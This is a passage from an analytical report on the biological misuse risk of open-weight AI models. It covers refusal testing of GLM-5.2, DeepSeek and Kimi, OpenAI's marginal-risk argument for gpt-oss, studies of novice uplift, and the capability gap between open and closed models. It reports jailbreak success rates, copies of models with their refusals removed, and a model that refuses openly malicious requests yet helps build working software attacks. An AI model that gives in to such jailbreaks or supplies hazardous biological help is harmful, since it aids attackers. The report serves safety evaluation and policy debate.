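CAISI used AI graders to decide whether each answer fully complied with the request, and measured detail by the share of a list of relevant keywords that appeared in the answer. Neither measure checks accuracy, so a factually wrong answer that used the right keywords could score as highly as a correct one. The results therefore can't show whether GLM-5.2 would give an attacker useful help.

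CAISI also tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. GLM-5.2 resisted them moderately well, and they often made its answers less detailed. This is a reason to take Z.ai's refusal training seriously, even though it covered too few biological questions.

#### An uneven comparison

CAISI compared Chinese models without added filters to American models that had them. It downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on its own servers, but it used the American models through their developers' services, with the same filters that ordinary customers encounter.

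Whether this comparison is fair depends on its purpose. Someone who runs GLM-5.2 privately gets the version CAISI tested, so the results are a realistic guide to what that person would encounter. They are weak evidence of how Z.ai's refusal training compares with Anthropic's or OpenAI's. They also don't cover Z.ai's own hosted service, where CAISI warns that tests might give different results.

The filters could account for a large part of the gap. In DeepSeek's safety report, a filter cut R1's unsafe answers by about two-thirds. CAISI used versions of some American models without their outer safeguards to measure what the models could do. If it had also published biological refusal rates for those versions, readers could have separated the effect of the filters from that of the training.

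#### Why another test found no refusals at all

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. BioTIER, by contrast, recorded refusals on a third of its hazardous questions.

The two results are compatible if GLM-5.2 responds mainly to how dangerous a request sounds. CAISI found this pattern in cybersecurity, where the model refused most openly malicious requests but never refused during ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. If the same is true in biology, the model's refusal rate would depend heavily on how testers phrased their requests, and a careful attacker would phrase theirs to sound harmless.

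### What CAISI found in DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). With a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three, responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American comparison models.

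Those requests were not specifically about biology, and TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* mentions phishing and malware among their subjects. CAISI again ran the weights locally, so the figure does not reflect the effect of the filter on DeepSeek's service. DeepSeek, whose interests are opposed to CAISI's, had reported a similar figure of 85.9 percent for the original R1 on reworded questions without the filter.

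CAISI may have an interest in the results, because it belongs to the Commerce Department and tests Chinese models under a White House plan. In the announcement of the DeepSeek results, the Commerce Secretary said that "American AI dominates". But DeepSeek's weights are public, so anyone who doubts the results can run similar tests. That is harder with a hosted model, because its owner may change it or refuse access.

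CAISI has published much less about biology than about other subjects. CAISI (2026) initially reported only the capabilities and costs of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model's biological safeguard results appeared later, as a comparison in the GLM-5.2 assessment. CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking covered capabilities and political censorship.

Moonshot offered its next major model, Kimi K3, as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks in a test environment. Moonshot could still have delayed the weights at that point, but the assessment contained no biological results.

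### What refusal rates leave out

A model might be less useful to an attacker than its refusal rate in these tests suggests, or much more willing to help. Marshall and colleagues describe a model's score as an upper limit on the information it gives away, because some of its answers may be wrong. CAISI describes its safeguard results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse them, because it tested only prompts and did not alter the weights.

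CTC Sentinel (2026) reports that open-weight models with their refusals removed showed an "almost complete absence of guardrails" in a pilot of a counter-terrorism test by Tech Against Terrorism. gpt-oss-120b ranked first among the open-weight models in BioTIER, with 47.1 percent, but that score does not measure the safeguards of a copy altered in this way.

Refusal rates still matter for unaltered copies, which many people use through commercial hosts or in other companies' products. If the host adds no filter, only the model's own refusals stop a casual request.

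Developers of open-weight models can't verify who uses a downloaded copy, so for questions in BioTIER's middle category they have to choose between refusing legitimate researchers and answering everyone. A low score may partly reflect a decision to favour researchers, although that can't excuse answering the 249 questions in the most dangerous category.

### What other developers disclose about biological testing

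Outside tests matter more because most Chinese developers seldom publish thorough results of their own. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 specific models, just nine of which had a result by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

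The count covers safety in general, so the number of models with biological results can be no higher. It also counts minor variants and flagship models equally, which may make the companies look more secretive about their most important releases than they are. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models, though the companies may have tested them privately.

The table compares five developers. "Not checked" means that the developer's own model cards and technical reports have not yet been searched, so it may have published something relevant.

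| Developer and models | Its own disclosures on biological testing | Outside results on biological refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Not checked; SemiAnalysis found few safety results across Chinese developers | Qwen3-235B Thinking refused fewer than 30% of BioTIER's hazardous questions; Qwen3.5 397B did slightly better |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | Not checked; the same general finding applies | K2.5 and K2.6 refused fewer than 30% in BioTIER; CAISI found K2.6 more willing to answer than GLM-5.2; the government assessment of K3 covered only cybersecurity |
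| Z.ai (GLM) | No safeguard results for GLM-5.2, according to CAISI; only a general description of the safety evaluations for GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 refused 33.4% in BioTIER and none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks |
| Google (Gemma) | Not checked | None in BioTIER, whose list of open-weight models does not include Gemma |
| Mistral | Not checked | Three models refused 9.1–10.2% in BioTIER |

Marshall and colleagues cite published reports in which Google placed two of its hosted models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, although Gemini 3 Pro reached an earlier warning threshold. Those reports can't replace tests of Gemma, because users can change Gemma's weights.

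Z.ai's stated position has changed the most. It published GLM-5.2 without any safeguard results, then endorsed testing under adversarial fine-tuning in its guidelines with Concordia AI. Z.ai would need to publish biological test results for GLM-5.3, both as released and after adversarial fine-tuning, for outsiders to judge whether its testing has improved as much as its guidelines.

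## Does a release add risk if similar models are already public?

If people can already download a model that would help them do harm, releasing another equally capable model adds little risk. OpenAI used this argument about marginal risk when it released gpt-oss. The argument is reasonable for a single release, but developers who rely on it can miss the danger of a long series of releases in which each model is slightly more capable than the last.

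### How OpenAI made the argument

Wallace and colleagues write that they gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company would have no meaningful way to intervene once gpt-oss was public. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can choose among all those already published.
2. A new model therefore adds risk only if it would help that person more than the best existing one.
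3. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the released version of gpt-oss.
4. The copy that OpenAI had fine-tuned to be dangerous did better, but on most tests its lead over the other open models was small or within the margin of error.
5. Publishing gpt-oss would therefore add little to what attackers could do.

The comparison with public models can change while a developer is preparing a release. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out after SecureBio had finished testing the altered gpt-oss. In OpenAI's tests, Kimi K2 did about as well as the altered copy on tacit knowledge, though neither new model matched gpt-oss on TroubleshootingBench. When another public model reaches similar capabilities, the marginal risk of gpt-oss falls even though gpt-oss is just as capable as before, so a developer that waits a few weeks may find that its model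 looks safer by comparison.

### What must be true for the argument to hold

The argument that a release adds little risk if similar models are public also assumes that models with similar scores are similarly useful to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only scores, and that models might differ in how easy they are to run or fine-tune and in how often they make things up. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single high-end chip, so it could help an attacker who lacks the equipment to run a bigger model with the same score.

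The tests must also be able to distinguish between the models. In the RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, and that recent models have improved mostly on difficult tasks that may matter more for real-world risk. Suppose every recent model correctly answers the easiest 80 questions on a 100-question test. If a new model gets 10 of the other 20 right and its predecessor got 5, the total rises only from 85 to 90, although the new model answered twice as many of the hard questions correctly.

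Similar models offset the risk of a release only if attackers can keep using them. That is a safe assumption for published weights but not for hosted models, because a company can add filters to a hosted model or withdraw it. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with its hosted model o3, but an open-weight model that only matches a hosted one can still add risk.

Finally, the release must not make later releases more dangerous. This is the hardest condition to check, because other developers can build on a published model and use it as the baseline for judging their own.

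### How small increases add up

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 20 percent on a test of dangerous biological skills. Ten developers then publish models one after another, and each beats the previous best by three points. Every developer can truthfully say that its release made little difference. If the test has a margin of error of several points, as some of OpenAI's did, each can say that it found no significant difference. But after the tenth release, the best open score has risen by 30 points, to 50 percent. If biosecurity experts considered anything above 45 percent too dangerous to publish, the ninth release crossed that line with the same three-point gain as each earlier release.

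Three points is a realistic step, since the altered gpt-oss led an unaltered R1-0528 by roughly 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's tests. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that "a series of open-weight releases" could reach High capability or beyond without any clear jump, so they ask developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

OpenAI did consider both. Its High threshold measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, so the baseline stays the same when a competitor releases a better model. A developer using a fixed baseline like this would notice the whole 30-point rise, which it would miss if it compared each release only with the best model from the previous month.

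Judging a release by how much risk it adds can also become circular. Two companies might each have an unreleased model well ahead of anything public, and each might release it because it expects the other to do the same. Both could then say their release added little risk, although neither would have been willing to go first.

### The defenders' reply

A defender of open release can answer that one developer's restraint would not have prevented the increase. If the fifth developer in the example withholds its model, the sixth will publish one that scores six points higher than the best public model, and the score will still reach 50 percent after the tenth. Withholding a model only delays the increase until someone else publishes an equally good one, and scientists and businesses cannot use it in the meantime.

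This argument is a good reply to anyone who expects a single company's restraint to make a large difference, but it is a weaker objection to a rule shared by all developers. If all ten developers had agreed not to publish any model above 45 percent, the ninth and tenth models would have stayed closed. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether developers in the United States, China and elsewhere would all follow such a rule.

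The reply also depends on another developer being close behind. One was close behind gpt-oss in August 2025, at least on most tests. A company whose model is many months ahead of every other open one can't make the same claim. By withholding the weights, it could give DNA suppliers and public health agencies more time to prepare.

### Do models help novices with biology?

These arguments matter only if access to a capable model helps people. Meta's 2024 study found no significant advantage for teams that planned an attack with Llama 3, but researchers have since tested much stronger models in two larger experiments, one in which novices worked on problems at a computer and one in which they worked in a laboratory.

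#### The computer study

For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in February 2026, researchers from Scale, SecureBio and several universities recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered questions from six test sets over two months, alternating between tasks where they could use AI models and tasks where they could use only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long task from the remaining two sets, either with models or without.

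People with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They could use several leading models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. About 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed, despite the models' safeguards.

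Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four test sets with expert scores. This doesn't mean that the novices had become experts, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that many participants would have scored higher by submitting a model's answer unchanged.

The result is strong evidence that models help untrained people answer difficult biology questions. The exact size of the effect is less certain, because ten people supplied the answers for six of the eight test sets, and a few participants found some of the questions online.

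#### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help novices do laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, ran the trial between June and August 2025. A co-author explained in a post for METR (2026) that o3 had already outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The trial was meant to test whether that ability would help a beginner in the laboratory.

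The researchers randomly assigned 153 people, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Seventy-six could use only the internet, while 77 could also use leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with their safety filters turned off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks, which together were a harmless stand-in for a more dangerous procedure. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work alone. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the people who judged success did not know who had used AI.

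The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The difference was not significant. People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was significant either. People with models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

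Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined the results from all five tasks. They estimated that models made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but the trial can't distinguish between no benefit and a doubling of the success rate. If models had raised completion of the core tasks by 40 percent, only about two more people would have finished.

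#### Why the results differ

Both studies used leading models from around the middle of 2025, so the models probably don't explain the difference. The tasks, however, were very different. In the computer study, participants succeeded by giving a correct answer, which a model could often supply directly. In the laboratory, participants had to get good advice, recognise that it was good, carry it out by hand and then do the same for the next step. A mistake at any point could ruin weeks of work.

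The internet was also a better alternative to models in the laboratory. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because a video can show a technique that is hard to put into words. A search engine helps a novice much less with a specialised written question. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the two studies and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

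Many people saw the laboratory result as evidence that the need for tacit knowledge protects against misuse by novices. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) complicates that reading with a later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks. It looked at one task that included a planning stage on the computer. The original records suggested that 56 people with models had planned correctly and only 12 of them, or 21 percent, had then succeeded. But only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41 percent. This is an upper estimate because the others might have failed at that stage even with a correct plan.

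Models had often given wrong advice, but the researchers, from SecureBio and RAND, found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes. A new trial might therefore find more uplift, but the reanalysis can't show how much, since nobody repeated the laboratory work with newer models. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak go further and argue that biosecurity specialists shouldn't rely on inexperience to stop attackers, because the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives their argument some support, since more than half of the people without AI completed one of the basic tasks.

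### How far open models trail closed ones

Both studies used hosted models, whose owners could later improve the safeguards. Those safeguards can keep a new capability from people who want to misuse it only until open-weight models reach the same level.

CAISI estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. It tested the model on nine benchmarks, some with unpublished questions, across five fields and found that the model performed about as well as GPT-5. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the model had appeared to be only about two months behind.

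The gap varied by subject. In CAISI's cybersecurity test, V4 Pro solved 32 percent of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent. In two tests of natural science, V4 Pro scored 74 and 90 percent, five or six points behind. The eight-month estimate may therefore overstate how far V4 Pro trailed in scientific knowledge, although neither science test measured whether a model could help someone misuse biology.

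Other estimates are mostly shorter. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report that favours openness, puts the average gap at around four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, covers only cybersecurity. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well.

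| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with leading US models in five fields | About 8 months |
| Barry | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with closed models in cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla | Open and closed models on Epoch AI's general index | About 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | The length of tasks that open and closed models can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December 2026 |
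| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the leading US open model, on the same index | 175 days at release |

None of these figures is specific to biology. They differ partly because they were measured at different times, and the gap grows every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell another 29 days behind in this way within a month of its release. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Still, the gap appears to have narrowed since 2024, when, according to Özcan and colleagues, Epoch AI put it at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

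### What happens when closed models reach High

OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025. If open models trail by four to eight months, they would have reached a similar general level between November 2025 and March 2026. CAISI's result fits that estimate, since CAISI considered V4 Pro comparable to GPT-5, which came out in August 2025.

This doesn't prove that V4 Pro or any other open model has High capability. OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent that classification as a precaution, and a model can match another on general tests without matching it in biology. But it would be unwise to assume that open models remain below the threshold just because nobody has publicly shown that one has crossed it.

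If a public model has already reached the High threshold in OpenAI's framework, a developer that considers only marginal risk could release any number of similar models, since each would add little risk. A developer that considers absolute risk would keep its own model closed, at some commercial cost and perhaps with little effect on attackers. That decision could still matter for more capable models, because the framework has a higher threshold, called Critical, and a series of releases that each add little risk could lead from High to Critical, just as it could lead to High.

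An open model that matches a hosted model's abilities still lacks its system-level safeguards. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show how much a developer may rely on those safeguards. An early version of the hosted model rarely refused requests in one of SecureBio's biosecurity tests when its outer filters were turned off, whereas versions with all their safeguards refused every time. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test even without the filters, and released the model on 17 November. If OpenAI had already published the early version's weights, it could not have corrected copies that others had downloaded.

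### When does withholding weights matter?

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) considers the biological danger very serious but does not campaign against release. Greenblatt estimates that publishing models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-protected hosted models had the same abilities. This figure is an average over many possible outcomes, most of which involve no attack.

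The estimate starts from an added chance of "somewhat more than 0.1%" per year of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed around 30 million people. A chance of exactly 0.1 percent would give 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require a chance of about 0.33 percent or a deadlier average pandemic. Greenblatt calls the figure very uncertain, and it depends heavily on how many people with at least some competence would attempt an attack.

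Greenblatt nevertheless thinks the benefits of such releases probably outweigh the expected deaths, because open weights help independent researchers study how to keep AI under control and make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent, so even a small reduction in that risk could save more lives than the releases would take. Anyone who considers a takeover much less likely, or thinks outside research does little to prevent one, should reach the opposite conclusion from the same estimate of deaths. Greenblatt also says the benefits would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

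On this view, withholding weights becomes important at a higher level of capability, when models can greatly speed up AI research or can copy themselves and survive without human help. Greenblatt is somewhat less certain that the same applies to models that can speed up the development of new biological weapons. Below that level, Greenblatt would not argue for or against release, but would press companies to keep their promises, test their models properly, filter virology out of the training data and support stricter DNA screening. Filtering out virology might reduce the risk by a factor of two or three.

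Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths is for having any such models publicly available, so it can't be counted again for each new release. If one is already public, a second of the same ability would add far fewer deaths. On this estimate, the first release above the threshold therefore matters most, and developers may not recognise it when it comes. In June 2025, Greenblatt gave perhaps a 35 percent chance that o3, tested with suitable methods, was already above the level set in companies' safety policies. Two months later, OpenAI used o3 as its example of a model below its High threshold.

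#### Thresholds for release

Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks, with stricter conditions for more capable models. They argue that the absence of a catastrophe so far isn't evidence of safety, because people may discover only after a model's release that it was dangerous. They also point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

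That last point is both the best reason for common thresholds and the main difficulty with them. A shared threshold would prevent the gradual increase in the ten-release example, but only if nearly all capable developers observed it. Developers would also need tests that can show when a model has crossed it, but the two novice studies gave very different impressions of models from the same period.

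#### Defenders of openness

Some people doubt that the threat is serious enough to justify restrictions. MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition reported in September 2026 that quite a few scientists think existing protections against AI-designed biological weapons are sufficient. The laboratory trial supports their caution about claims that a chatbot can turn a beginner into a bioterrorist. But it didn't test 2026 models or people who already have some training, so it is less reassuring about them.

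Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, emphasises what people do with open models. Its examples include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who use a small model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava plants offline. These benefits are real, and a general ban on open weights could threaten them. But a threshold for the most capable models need not affect them, since neither kind of model needs to be able to troubleshoot virology experiments.

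Restricting capable models whose weights are already public is futile, because nobody can recall the weights. Others consider restriction futile in general for this reason, but the argument is much weaker for models that don't yet exist in open form. If open models trail closed ones by even three or four months, there will always be some such models.
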